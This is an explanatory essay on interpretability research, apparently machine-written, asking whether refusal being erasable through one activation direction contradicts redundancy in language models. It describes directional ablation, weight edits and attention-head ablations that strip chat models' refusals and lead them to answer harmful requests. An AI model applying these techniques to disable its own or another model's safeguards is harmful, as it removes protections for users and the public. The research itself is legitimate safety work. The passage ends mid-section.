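# Refusal and a single activation direction: does it contradict the view that language models are pervasively redundant?

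## What would redundancy inside a language model look like, and what would count against it?

Developers train chat models, the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with a weapon. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network does through its internal parts, have looked for what produces these refusals. In many chat models, they found that refusal largely stops when they erase a single direction from the model's internal activations.

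That result seems to conflict with an older one. When researchers disable one part of a language model, other parts often make up much of the loss, which suggests that models work through several parallel routes and that no single part matters very much. Refusal may be an exception, or the two results may concern different things. We can't tell which without knowing exactly what the experimenters removed in each case.

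### Components and directions

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. At each token position it keeps a vector, the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds something to it. Within a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and an MLP, made up of simple units called neurons, transforms the information already at that position. After the last layer, the model rescales the vector and converts it into a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. A higher logit means a more probable token. Much of this research began on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, 12 attention heads per layer, and a residual stream of 768 numbers at each position.

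Because the parts only ever add, the stream that any layer receives is a plain sum. As Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, writes it,

$$x = \text{token embedding} + \text{position embedding} + \sum_c \Delta_c,$$

where $\Delta_c$ is the output of component $c$ and the sum runs over all components before that layer. A component is anything that writes to the stream: a head, an MLP layer, a single neuron.

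A direction, unlike a component, is a unit vector $r$ in the same space as $x$, and the projection $r \cdot x$ measures how strongly it is present. Since $x$ is a sum, the projection is also a sum, with a term $r \cdot \Delta_c$ for each component. Component ablation replaces the output of one head, layer or neuron, which removes all of that component's $\Delta_c$, whatever its direction. Directional ablation removes only the part of $x$ that lies along $r$, whichever components contributed to it.

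Suppose twenty heads each write an equal amount along $r$. Ablating one head removes a twentieth of the signal, while ablating $r$ removes all of it. A model could therefore have plenty of redundancy among its heads but none in the direction they share, and most of the apparent conflict over refusal depends on this possibility.

Wang gives a harmless example, induction, which is the ability to copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. Using only the weights, Wang identified a two-dimensional subspace of the residual stream that many heads use. Deleting it removed 82 to 96 per cent of induction in six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Wang got a similar result by ablating a whole community of heads, including all five known induction heads, which reduced in-context copying by 94.7 per cent. Deleting the subspace is the narrower intervention, but it depends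 on picking the right subspace. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field by Bereska and Gavves, describes such subspaces as places where researchers hypothesise that a feature is located.

### Necessity, sufficiency and mediation

Experimenters usually test a part's role by activation patching, which means running the model on two similar prompts and copying an activation from one run into the other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) distinguishes two versions. Copying an activation from a run that shows the behaviour into a run without it tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the other way tests whether the activation being replaced is necessary to maintain it.

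The two tests can give different results, which Heimersheim and Nanda explain with logic gates. Suppose a behaviour occurs if either A or B is active (an OR gate). Corrupting A alone does nothing, because B still works, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both A and B (an AND gate), corrupting either one breaks it, and restoring only one does not bring it back. Redundancy is the OR case, so each component is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a version of this for an idealised model. If several carriers each hold enough signal to flip a decision, patching any one of them flips it, but ablating any one of them does not.

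Inducing refusal by adding a direction is therefore weak evidence on redundancy. It shows that the direction is sufficient, which would also be true of a model with ten spare routes to refusal. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes roughly the same distinction, using refusal as its worked example. If an intervention changes refusal, researchers can claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions, but not that the target is *the* refusal mechanism. The paper also defines necessity more strictly than Heimersheim and Nanda do, as a claim about what would have happened on one particular prompt, with a stated list of what stays fixed. For a dispute about redundancy, it is probably enough to use the looser experimental sense, in which a variable is necessary if the behaviour does not survive its removal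 on the prompts tested.

A variable mediates an effect when it lies on a path from the input to the output. The standard measure, the natural indirect effect, compares the output $Y$ on a prompt $a$ with the output on the same prompt after resetting the mediator $M$ to its value on an altered prompt $a'$:

$$\text{NIE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a))] - \mathbb{E}[Y(a, M(a'))].$$

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that a transformer's residual stream carries information past every component, so the architecture gives each one a bypass. The measured effect of a head then includes an interaction term, which reflects how much the head's influence depends on what the rest of the model is doing at the time. A component with a working substitute can score near zero because of this term alone.

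A bottleneck is a mediator that every route to the behaviour passes through. The complete residual stream at one layer, across all token positions, is trivially a bottleneck for everything the model does. Narrow bottlenecks are more interesting, and if every route to refusal passed through one direction out of several thousand, that bottleneck would be about as narrow as possible.

### The evidence for spare routes

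The modern discussion of redundancy in language models starts with *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is Mary, the indirect object, and the model assigns it a higher probability than John more than 99 per cent of the time. The paper measured performance as the difference between the two names' logits, which averaged 3.56, and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Three of these, the name mover heads, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

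They then knocked out all three name movers at once, replacing their outputs with averages taken over similar sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads, which had contributed little before, now wrote the name. Wang and colleagues labelled eight of them backup name movers, though they acknowledge that the cut-off was arbitrary and the group varied: four behave much like the originals, while one mostly copies the wrong name. Two heads that normally write against the correct name also did so less after the knockout, and one of them began writing in its favour. So part of the recovery came from reduced opposition, which is not quite the same as having spare components that do the original heads' job.

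*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) has since tested whether the backups produce the recovery. On its prompts, knocking out the name movers reduced the margin between the names from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Freezing the backups at their outputs from before the knockout, so that they could not respond to it, lowered the margin by another 0.57. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate removals. That excess is better evidence of redundancy than the small loss from the first knockout, because removing a head that plays no part in the task would also cause little loss.

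They also show why backups are easy to miss. One can construct a model in which a fully dormant backup and an irrelevant head give identical results before the knockout on every measurement that tests one component at a time. Their evidence is weaker outside GPT-2. In eight other models, the heads their method selected made the induction circuit more complete than random heads did, but the correlation between their score and measured repair averaged only about 0.12 across mechanisms.

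Wang and colleagues guessed that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so would favor models with spares. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation.

McGrath and colleagues used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport a given athlete plays, to compare a layer's direct and total effects. The direct effect is the change in the answer's logit when that layer's output changes and everything else stays at its original value. The total effect is the change when later layers can respond too. One would expect the total effect of an ablation to be at least as large as the direct effect, because the ablation removes both the layer's own contribution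 and the input that later layers depended on. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. In one example, after they ablated the attention heads of layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before. When they ablated middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the later layers together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit.

That 70 per cent combines two effects. One is the Hydra effect proper, in which later attention heads compensate. The other comes from late MLP layers, which normally suppress the most likely token and suppress it less when it has less support. The mix changes with depth, and by layer 23 of 32 nearly all of the response came from the MLP layers. McGrath and colleagues offered only a conjecture about why these effects exist in a model that never loses a layer in normal use. They suggested that training may occasionally break a component,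 which would make robustness useful.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the test to ordinary text and removed only single attention heads. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up for the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many later-layer heads across several model families, mostly on the 2 per cent of tokens where each head contributes most.

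It was also messy. Repair was usually incomplete, it varied enormously from token to token for the same head, and on some tokens it overshot, so that the model did better without the head. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any single mechanism explains it, and the two they identified are not what one would picture as a spare route:

- The final normalisation step, LayerNorm, divides the stream by a measure of its length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so everything left in it gets scaled up. As a rough indication, this alone made up for around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect.
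- Some neurons partly cancel what an earlier head writes. If the head adds $x$ to a logit and the neurons take away $0.7x$, then deleting the head deletes the cancellation too, and the net loss is only $0.3x$.

Neither involves a second part that can do the first part's job. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and interpret self-repair in general as the release of opposition that was already present. The LayerNorm explanation, at least, does not account for most of the name-moving case. When Gong and colleagues held normalisation fixed, the backup heads kept about 80 per cent of their growth in importance. Rushing and Nanda's own, more speculative, account does allow for real spares. On this view, the stream holds a provisional answer and each layer reduces whatever error remains in it, so if one head fails to do a job, a later head can still detect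 that the job is needed and do it. As an exception, they report anecdotally that induction heads, and the heads that feed them, do not seem to get repaired.

### A strong claim and a weak claim

"Language models are redundant" can mean at least two things, and the evidence supports them very unequally.

The strong claim is that every behaviour has spare routes at every level, whether one removes layers, heads, neurons or directions. A single one of these components would refute the claim if removing it abolished a behaviour but left the model otherwise working. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 Small could lose any one MLP layer except the first and still handle the Mary-and-John task reasonably well. McGrath and colleagues likewise found large total effects from ablating early layers. Neither result is a clear counterexample, because early layers feed everything after them, and removing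 one may damage the whole model. The unrepaired induction heads are a better candidate, if the anecdote holds up.

The weak claim is that most single components are dispensable for most behaviours, so one counterexample cannot refute it. Refuting it would require ablating components one at a time, across many behaviours and models, and finding that the typical loss is large and stays unrepaired. Nothing in the work on self-repair suggests this result; even the incomplete repair that Rushing and Nanda measured usually left only a small loss. But the weak claim could be true even without redundancy, since most components may be dispensable for a given task because they never took part in it. Only removing components jointly, as Gong and colleagues did, can distinguish these unused components from backups.

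The single-direction result on refusal is relevant to the strong claim but not to the weak one. Even if erasing one direction stops refusal, no single head has to be indispensable, since many heads may write along that direction. Refuting the weak claim, even for refusal alone, would require showing that for most of the heads or layers involved, ablating just that one causes a large drop in refusal.

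For the result to count against the strong claim, the erasure has to leave the model's other abilities roughly intact, and erasing a random direction has to have a much smaller effect. The random baseline is needed because an effect that looks specific to one direction may be something the network does to any direction. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) re-examined a pattern in which each layer appears to cancel what the previous one wrote, and found that random directions are damped nearly as much.

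The result would also fail as a counterexample if a second direction still produced refusal after the first was erased. That would be redundancy in the strict, OR-gate sense. Finding a second direction that induces refusal when added would not establish this, for the reason given above about sufficiency. If erasing either of two directions stopped refusal, the two would form an AND gate, and refusal would depend on more than one internal variable without having a backup.

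The classic studies of self-repair make no prediction on this point. Rushing and Nanda studied units as small as heads and neurons, which are still components, and they tracked only direct effects on logits, a restriction they call a strong limitation of their work. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers because, they explain, nobody had settled on the right unit of analysis. They left open whether there is a Hydra effect for features, the meaningful directions in activation space, as well as for logits.

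## What did the single-direction experiments on refusal show?

Research on what produces refusals began with components, as the work on self-repair had. In *Refusal mechanisms*, Arditi and Obeso (2023) studied Llama-2 7B Chat, an open model from Meta, using 32 requests of the form "Tell me how to make a pie", half naming something harmless and half something dangerous. They copied activations from a dangerous request into a harmless one and measured how far this moved the model from "Sure" towards "Sorry" as its next token. Six attention heads stood out. Copying in only their outputs made the model answer a question about pies with warnings about illegal ingredients, and doubling their contribution made it refuse outright.

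In the reverse test, the researchers ablated the six heads on a dangerous request, or reset them to their outputs on a harmless one, and the model still refused strongly. Arditi concluded, in a comment under the post, that the heads were sufficient for refusal but not necessary, and that other pathways must trigger it too, which is the OR-gate pattern. Yet the six heads wrote in similar directions, and when the researchers subtracted the average of those directions from the residual stream, the model complied. The evidence was limited to a few sample replies from one small model, and subtracting a direction can push activations past the point of removing it. Still, the result suggested that refusal depended on the direction the heads shared, even though other pathways could substitute for the heads themselves.

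### Erasing and adding a direction

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on 13 open chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They had first tried to trace refusal component by component. According to their preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, this gave them the rough outlines of a circuit but little insight, so they looked for directions instead.

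For each model, they averaged the activations on 128 harmful requests and on 128 harmless ones and took the difference, keeping another 32 requests of each kind for validation. Scaled to length 1, this difference-in-means vector is the direction $r$. Directional ablation then replaces every activation $x$ with

$$x' = x - r(r \cdot x).$$

Suppose the residual stream held three numbers instead of several thousand, with $x = (5, 5, 2)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. The projection of $x$ onto $r$ is $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. Subtracting $7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0)$ leaves $x' = (0.8, -0.6, 2)$, whose projection onto $r$ is zero. The subtraction doesn't change the part of $x$ at right angles to $r$, which includes the third number.

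The researchers did this at every layer and every token position, so no part of the model could pass on a signal along $r$. To induce refusal, they instead added the difference-in-means vector, at its original length, at every token position but only one layer. For example, if harmless requests average 1 along $r$ and harmful ones average 7, they would add $6r$, which moves a typical harmless request to the harmful average.

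Because the experiment ablates $r$ at every layer, it can't detect self-repair along the refusal direction itself. If later heads respond to the loss by writing more along $r$, as later heads do in the Hydra effect, the ablation removes that contribution too. The experiment can still detect a backup that uses a different direction.

Two other results suggest that such repair is usually weak. Arditi reported that the ablation only matters in a narrow range of layers, and that the team ablated everywhere because it was simpler. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, edited the stream at a single layer near the middle of the network, at every token position so that no information could flow around the edit. Later layers could still write the signal again, but the edit steered refusal in ten models with varying success. In some of them, no method they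 tried gave full control.

Marshall and colleagues also object to the formula because setting a projection to zero removes something only if zero means it is absent. This is not guaranteed, since typical activations can lie far from the origin. When they ablated the refusal direction in an RWKV model, which is a recurrent network, not a transformer, the model produced nonsense. When they moved the projection to its average on harmless requests instead of to zero, the model produced coherent text.

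The objection probably matters less for the 13 transformers, because Arditi noted that most harmless requests have a projection of about zero on the refusal direction. Erasing the direction on a harmful request therefore roughly resets the projection to its value on a harmless one, which is the kind of reset used to define the natural indirect effect. This also makes the word "mediated" in the paper's title easier to defend.

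### What happened to refusals and to other abilities

Arditi and colleagues tested the ablation on 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten categories, such as fraud, harassment and malware. They scored the responses in two ways. The refusal score is the share of responses that contain a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry" or "As an AI assistant". The safety score is the share that Llama Guard 2, a classifier from Meta, classifies as free of harmful content.

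Refusals fell sharply in all 13 models. In Llama-3 8B, for instance, the refusal score dropped from 0.95 to 0.01 and the safety score from 0.97 to 0.15. After the ablation, only one response in 100 contained a refusal phrase, but the classifier judged 15 to be safe, so at least 14 were judged safe without containing a refusal phrase.

Some of that gap may come from the way the scores work. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that phrase matching miscounts cases where a model declines without using a listed phrase, or apologises and then complies. Arditi also gave the example of a broken model that only outputs "turtle turtle turtle", which would score 0 for refusal and 1 for safety. The low safety score is therefore more informative than the low refusal score, since a model has to produce something recognisably harmful to get it. Llama-3 8B did so about 85 times out of 100.

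The second intervention also made the models refuse when they were given 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. In the preview post, Gemma 7B with the vector added declines to list five books about machine learning, saying this would be unethical. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) later confirmed that difference-in-means directions induce refusal in every model it examined. The original team found this result unsurprising because earlier work had already induced refusal by steering. The new result was an ablation that consistently stopped refusal while leaving the model coherent.

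To measure how coherent the models remained, the team ran standard benchmarks before and after removing the direction. In the largest model of each family, the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. Scores on it fell in all five models, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues point out that many of its questions deal with misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics that models refuse to discuss. The drop is small next to the change in refusal, but it suggests that the direction affects more than the decision to refuse.

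Models without the direction could still write the usual refusal phrases when a prompt called for them, so the ablation had not stopped refusals simply by making those phrases impossible to produce.

A fair test also needs a comparison with random directions, for the reason given in the previous section. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) made this comparison in newer models. Ablating up to ten random directions left refusal rates unchanged in Qwen 3 8B and 14B, but made the smallest model tested noticeably more compliant. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) found no clear effect from random directions on abstention, a related behaviour in which a model declines to answer because a question is ambiguous or beyond its knowledge. The choice of direction therefore seems to matter, at least in larger models.

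### Necessary under which conditions?

The two interventions support calling the direction necessary and sufficient for refusal only if both terms are qualified. Necessity matters more for redundancy.

An ablation can only show that a feature is necessary for the prompts tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, makes the general point that another feature might compensate on different inputs. The original paper on refusal contains a fairly clear example of this.

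Developers often place a system prompt before a conversation to set out how a chat model should behave. Llama-2's default system prompt includes instructions to be safe and avoid harmful content. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 70B and ran it on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, the model answered 62.9 per cent of them without the system prompt but only 4.4 per cent with it. Qwen models mostly complied in both conditions.

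In Llama-2 70B, a few sentences of instructions restored most of the behaviour that the ablation had removed. This seems to be a second mechanism for refusal, which might work in at least two ways. The model may be following an instruction not to produce harmful content, much as it would follow an instruction to write in French, without using what it learned in safety training. Or the system prompt may lead the model to represent refusal along a somewhat different direction, which the experimenters missed because they computed theirs from other prompts. Either would be a problem for the claim that all refusal depends on the one direction they removed. The first would still allow the narrower claim that refusal of harmful requests depends on that direction when nothing in the prompt asks for refusal.

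Even without a system prompt, where the success rate was 62.9 per cent, more than a third of the requests got no harmful answer. Some of those responses may have been refusals, and others may have been failed or evasive attempts to help, but the success rate does not distinguish between them. *Position* (2026), an audit of causal claims in interpretability research, lists among the field's usual unstated assumptions that the behavioural score reflects the property researchers care about. That assumption fails in both directions here, because a low rate of refusal phrases can overstate compliance and a low rate of harmful answers can overstate refusal. The finding still holds in models like Llama-3 8B, where both scores changed substantially, but it is harder to say how much refusal remained in Llama-2 70B.

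The tests were also limited in scope. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, points out that the original demonstration was in English. The demonstration also consisted of direct requests that the models normally refuse, which is a sensible place to start but leaves out refusals for other reasons, such as a lack of ability.

### Sufficient for what, and what does the direction mean?

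Adding the direction induces refusal in a model that is otherwise intact. This is a weaker kind of sufficiency than the one in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability, which requires the behaviour to occur when only the part in question is active. A single direction can't be tested this way, because a model reduced to one number at each position couldn't write a sentence. The later layers have to turn the signal into words, and the experiment doesn't show how they do so.

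An intervention may also work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes an example from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues, in which a direction combines a part that varies with the concept but does not affect the output with a normally dormant part that does. Patching along the combined direction transfers the variation from the first part to the second, which then changes the answer.

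Ablation is not immune to this. Let $a$ and $b$ be perpendicular unit vectors for the idle and the influential part, and suppose the activation is $x = ca$, with nothing along $b$. Ablating the combined direction $(a + b)/\sqrt{2}$ gives

$$x' = \tfrac{c}{2}a - \tfrac{c}{2}b,$$

so an operation meant to remove a signal has created one along $b$.

A difference-in-means direction is less exposed to the problem than a direction found by searching for the largest effect on behaviour. If the influential part really is dormant, it has the same value on harmful and harmless requests, so subtracting one average from the other removes it. But the difference still includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of requests on average, including both their harmfulness and the models' readiness to refuse. Because the models refuse almost exactly the harmful requests, the two are nearly impossible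 to separate with these data.

Arditi and colleagues do not claim to have separated refusal from harmfulness. They call the vectors "refusal directions" for convenience and say that they might represent harm, danger, or nothing a human could interpret. Some of their evidence points towards harm. In base models, which have not yet been trained to act as assistants, activations along the same direction already distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Arditi tentatively suggested that base models learn a feature for harmfulness and that safety training connects refusal to it. The replies that steering produces also fit this interpretation, since a model steered to refuse a request for a list of books on machine learning says that the books could be misused.

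For redundancy, what the direction represents matters less than where it comes in the causal chain leading to refusal. If it represents harmfulness, erasing it prevents refusal by removing the model's reason to refuse, and the mechanisms that produce refusals may be intact and as redundant as anything else in the model. The system prompt result would fit this view, because an explicit instruction gives the model another reason to refuse. If the direction is closer to the decision itself, an instruction should be less able to restore refusal after the direction is erased. The 2024 experiments don't distinguish between these possibilities, and some later work uses causal language more cautiously. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same two interventions but treats them as tests of whether a direction is relevant to refusal, without claiming to establish mediation.

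### The case for refusal as a bottleneck

People who regard refusal as a counterexample to redundancy can accept most of these qualifications. They claim that when a chat model refuses an ordinary harmful request, whatever it has computed about the request reaches the output through one direction, and that no other mechanism compensates when that direction is removed. This doesn't require that a single head produces refusal, that the direction means "refuse", or that no prompt could ever get a refusal from a model without it.

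The contrast with the six heads in Llama-2 7B is probably the best evidence for this. The model kept refusing with those heads disabled, so something else substituted for them, as studies of self-repair find in this kind of experiment. But directional ablation did stop refusal in the same model family, even though it removes only one dimension of the residual stream. It blocks repair along $r$, but a head could still write the same information to the remaining dimensions, of which Llama-3 8B has 4,095. On these prompts, no such backup made much difference.

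The side effects also support this view. A model that loses the refusal direction still does about as well on exam questions and can still write an apology on request, whereas removing an early layer may damage the whole model. The result is unlikely to be a quirk of one model, because it appeared in five families from different developers and across a 40-fold range of sizes.

One good reply in defense of pervasive redundancy is that stopping refusal by erasing one direction doesn't show that only that direction would work. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* has since found whole cones of directions that do. But this supports redundancy less than it seems to, because if erasing any one of these directions stops refusal, they resemble the inputs to an AND gate, which are all needed, more than backups, which would keep refusal working when one was erased.

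The second reply, based on Llama-2's system prompt, is stronger because refusal did survive the loss of the direction there. Someone who believes in the bottleneck can answer that redundancy means having several routes to the same behaviour, and that obeying an instruction to avoid harmful content is a different behaviour from the refusal that safety training produces. Whether that answer works depends on what counts as the same behaviour. The two are hard to distinguish from the outside, since a user sees a refusal either way. If they count as one behaviour, refusal in Llama-2 is redundant. Treating them as two preserves the counterexample, but only for refusals that no instruction in the prompt has asked for, and the refusals that remain without a system prompt still need to be explained.

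The experiments also provide limited evidence about models in general. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* presents its method as an existence proof that such a direction can be found, not as the best way to find one, and leaves open whether the result would hold for larger or differently trained models. OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models are a reported exception.

Refusal may not be unusual in having its own direction. Neel Nanda, who supervised the project, wrote in a later review of the preview post that the work was a fallback after the search for a circuit, and that it was already standard wisdom that most concepts are single directions. If this is right, we still need to explain why erasing the direction has such a large effect, because a model can represent a concept along one direction and still have other ways of producing the associated behaviour.

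## Can many components produce one refusal direction and back one another up?

A model can send all its refusals through one direction and still have many redundant components that produce that direction. A toy model shows how this is possible and which kinds of redundancy the single-direction experiments could have detected.

### Five heads writing along one direction

Suppose a model has five attention heads in successive layers. On a harmful request, each head writes 1 unit along the refusal direction $r$, and the model refuses if the final projection onto $r$ is at least 3. The projection is normally 5, so ablating any two heads leaves 3 and the model still refuses. No single head is necessary. Erasing $r$ reduces the projection to 0, and the model complies.

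Nothing in this model responds to damage. It just has more signal than it needs. To add self-repair (the Hydra effect), let the fifth head, which comes last, replace 70 per cent of whatever is missing when the stream reaches it. If $s$ is the projection at that point, normally 4, the head writes

$$1 + 0.7(4 - s).$$

If we erase $r$ once, just before the fifth head, the projection $s$ falls to 0, the head writes $1 + 0.7 \times 4 = 3.8$, and the model refuses. If we erase $r$ at every layer, as *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* does, the head still writes 3.8, but the next erasure removes it. The table gives the final projection for several ablations; the model refuses when this is 3 or more.

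| What the experimenter ablates | Without repair | With repair |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 |
| One of the first four heads | 4 | 4.7 |
| Three of the first four heads | 2 | 4.1 |
| All of the first four heads | 1 | 3.8 |
| $r$, once, just before the fifth head | 1 | 3.8 |
| $r$, at every layer | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, repair makes no difference. The result would also be 0 if a single head wrote all 5 units, or if fifty heads wrote a tenth of a unit each. Ablating $r$ at every layer therefore can't show how many components write along $r$, or whether any are spare.

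Erasing $r$ everywhere can detect a route that avoids $r$, such as a sixth head that writes 3 units along a perpendicular direction $q$, if a projection of 3 onto $q$ also makes the model refuse. Few of the prompts tested in 2024 can have had such a working route, but two sorts of backup could have escaped notice. A route that writes only 1 or 2 units along $q$ would not produce refusal by itself. Erasing $r$ everywhere also disables any head that has to read $r$ before it writes along $q$, even though that head might have been able to replace one of the later heads.

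So a model can have redundant components without redundant directions, or the reverse. The single-direction result is evidence against redundant directions, but testing for redundant components requires experiments on the components themselves.

The repair formula can also be written as $3.8 - 0.7s$. On this reading, the fifth head always pushes towards refusal by 3.8 units and cancels 70 per cent of what the earlier heads wrote. Ahmad and colleagues attribute self-repair to this kind of constant opposition, and in the name-moving task, all seven heads that fitted their account worked this way. The two descriptions predict the same numbers in the table, but they differ on whether the model has a backup in any interesting sense.

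### How many components write the refusal direction?

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured how much each component contributes to the refusal signal at the last token before the answer begins in OLMo-3 7B Instruct, an open chat model from Ai2. The signal can be split by component because it is a projection of a sum.

No single attention head dominated. Heads were scored on how specifically each writes along the refusal direction. The top head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the heads' total score, the top ten for 45 per cent, and the top 67 for 80 per cent. One of the top ten wrote against refusal. MLP layers contributed 38 per cent of everything written to the direction at that token.

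Calculating these shares correctly requires accounting for OLMo-3's normalisation, which rescales each component's output before adding it to the stream. A first calculation that ignored this gave contributions that added up to about three times the real total, with an MLP share of only 23 per cent. After the correction, the contributions added up almost exactly to the real total. Reblitz-Richardson found a similarly spread-out pattern in Llama-3.1 8B, where the MLP share was 30 per cent.

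Yet a single-direction edit to OLMo-3's weights cut its refusals on a held-out set of harmful requests from 57.5 per cent to zero. This is close to the toy model, with dozens of components writing along a direction that the experimenter can remove all at once.

However, having many writers doesn't guarantee redundancy. If the toy model needed all 5 units to refuse, losing any one of its five writers would stop refusal. Redundancy depends on the margin between the signal a model normally has and the signal it needs. Dividing the signal into each writer's contribution doesn't reveal that margin, so one has to remove heads and see whether the model still refuses.

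The heads might instead have different functions. In a comment under *Refusal mechanisms*, a reader asked why Llama-2 would have six heads for refusal when one would do, and suggested that they might respond to different subcategories of harm. If so, a request about weapons might activate only one or two of them, and the others would not compensate if those failed. The heads' similar output directions fit this idea as well as they fit redundancy. Four of the heads turned up with every prompt format tested, but those tests did not vary the kind of harm.

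### What happens when researchers remove heads

Llama-2 7B Chat kept refusing without the six heads, but that result comes from only a few sample prompts. In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) ran a larger test on Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Two people who did not know which heads Frank had ablated judged whether each response was a refusal, and they agreed on 194 of 198 responses.

Without any ablation, all 33 responses were refusals. Ablating the single head that seemed most important for starting the process left 32. Ablating five heads in one layer left 30, as did ablating seven heads in another. Ablating ten heads spread over several layers left only 8. The toy model does roughly the same when the experimenter uses up its margin. However, samples of 33 are too small to rule out a modest effect from the smaller ablations. For the single head, the confidence interval for the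 change in refusal rate runs from a fall of 15 percentage points to a rise of 8.

Frank's results suggest that ablating just any ten heads would not have had the same effect as ablating the ten selected ones. Ablating a fourth group, 26 heads chosen in a different way, left 14 refusals, more than ablating the ten selected heads did. However, none of Frank's conditions removed ten random heads.

The result was different in Gemma-2 2B, where ablating every group of heads that Frank had identified reduced the automated count of refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29. Gemma may have a bigger margin or rely more on its MLP layers, or the search may have missed the heads that matter.

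The main evidence on the other side comes from Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They reported that disabling a single attention head was enough to make the Llama-2 model studied in *Refusal mechanisms* answer most of the harmful requests. For each request, they disabled the head whose removal most changed the model's next-token probabilities. This raised the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 4 to 64 per cent. In Vicuna 7B, another chat model, the share rose from 27 to 55 per cent. Choosing a different head for each request would make any one head look more important than it is, but they also searched for a single head that mattered across a set of requests, and disabling that head raised the share to 72 per cent.

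If one head out of many were indispensable, refusal in Llama-2 would not be redundant even among components. But the result depends heavily on how the head is disabled. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods. One shrinks the head's output to almost nothing, which is the usual form of component ablation. The other flattens the head's attention, so that the head averages all the preceding tokens equally and writes that average to the stream. Flattening did more damage in both models, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that shrinking the output does not significantly change the model's behaviour.

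They take this to mean that the head extracts safety-related features from the prompt. But a head whose output is close to zero can't pass on any features either, so if the model needed them, shrinking the output should have hurt about as much as flattening did. A more likely explanation is that flattening adds something harmful. In the toy model, removing one head lowers the projection by at most 1, before any repair. A head that writes the wrong thing can lower it by much more. If it writes $-2$ where it used to write 1, the projection falls from 5 to 2 and the model complies. If this explanation is right, the results of the two Llama-2 studies are consistent about removal, and Zhou and colleagues have shown that one malfunctioning head can overwhelm the rest, which is a kind of fragility that can exist even in a model with spare heads.

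Other studies that remove heads in bulk mostly support the idea of a margin. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025), Llama-3 gave harmful answers after losing 50 heads. The paper treats this as evidence that safety is too concentrated, since it identifies the same heads for many different requests, but 50 heads is still many more than one. A Qwen model behaved differently. It answered that it wasn't sure what the user meant in none of its responses with 50 heads ablated, 4 per cent with 100 and 46 per cent with 200. Many of these replies begin with "I'm sorry", so a phrase-matching score would count them as refusals, although they look more like confusion.

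The studies also differ on where the important heads are. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* places them mainly in the middle and upper layers. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025), which studied models that can reason before they answer, found the most influential heads in the lower layers. Removing those heads lowered a refusal score, computed from the model's activations, more than removing random heads did. The two papers used different models and selected heads in different ways, so both may be right, but none of these lists should be treated as the definitive set of refusal heads.

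### Do later heads repair the loss?

A model that still works after losing a few heads may have more signal than it needs, as in the "without repair" column of the table. Self-repair is a stronger claim, because it requires later components to change their output.

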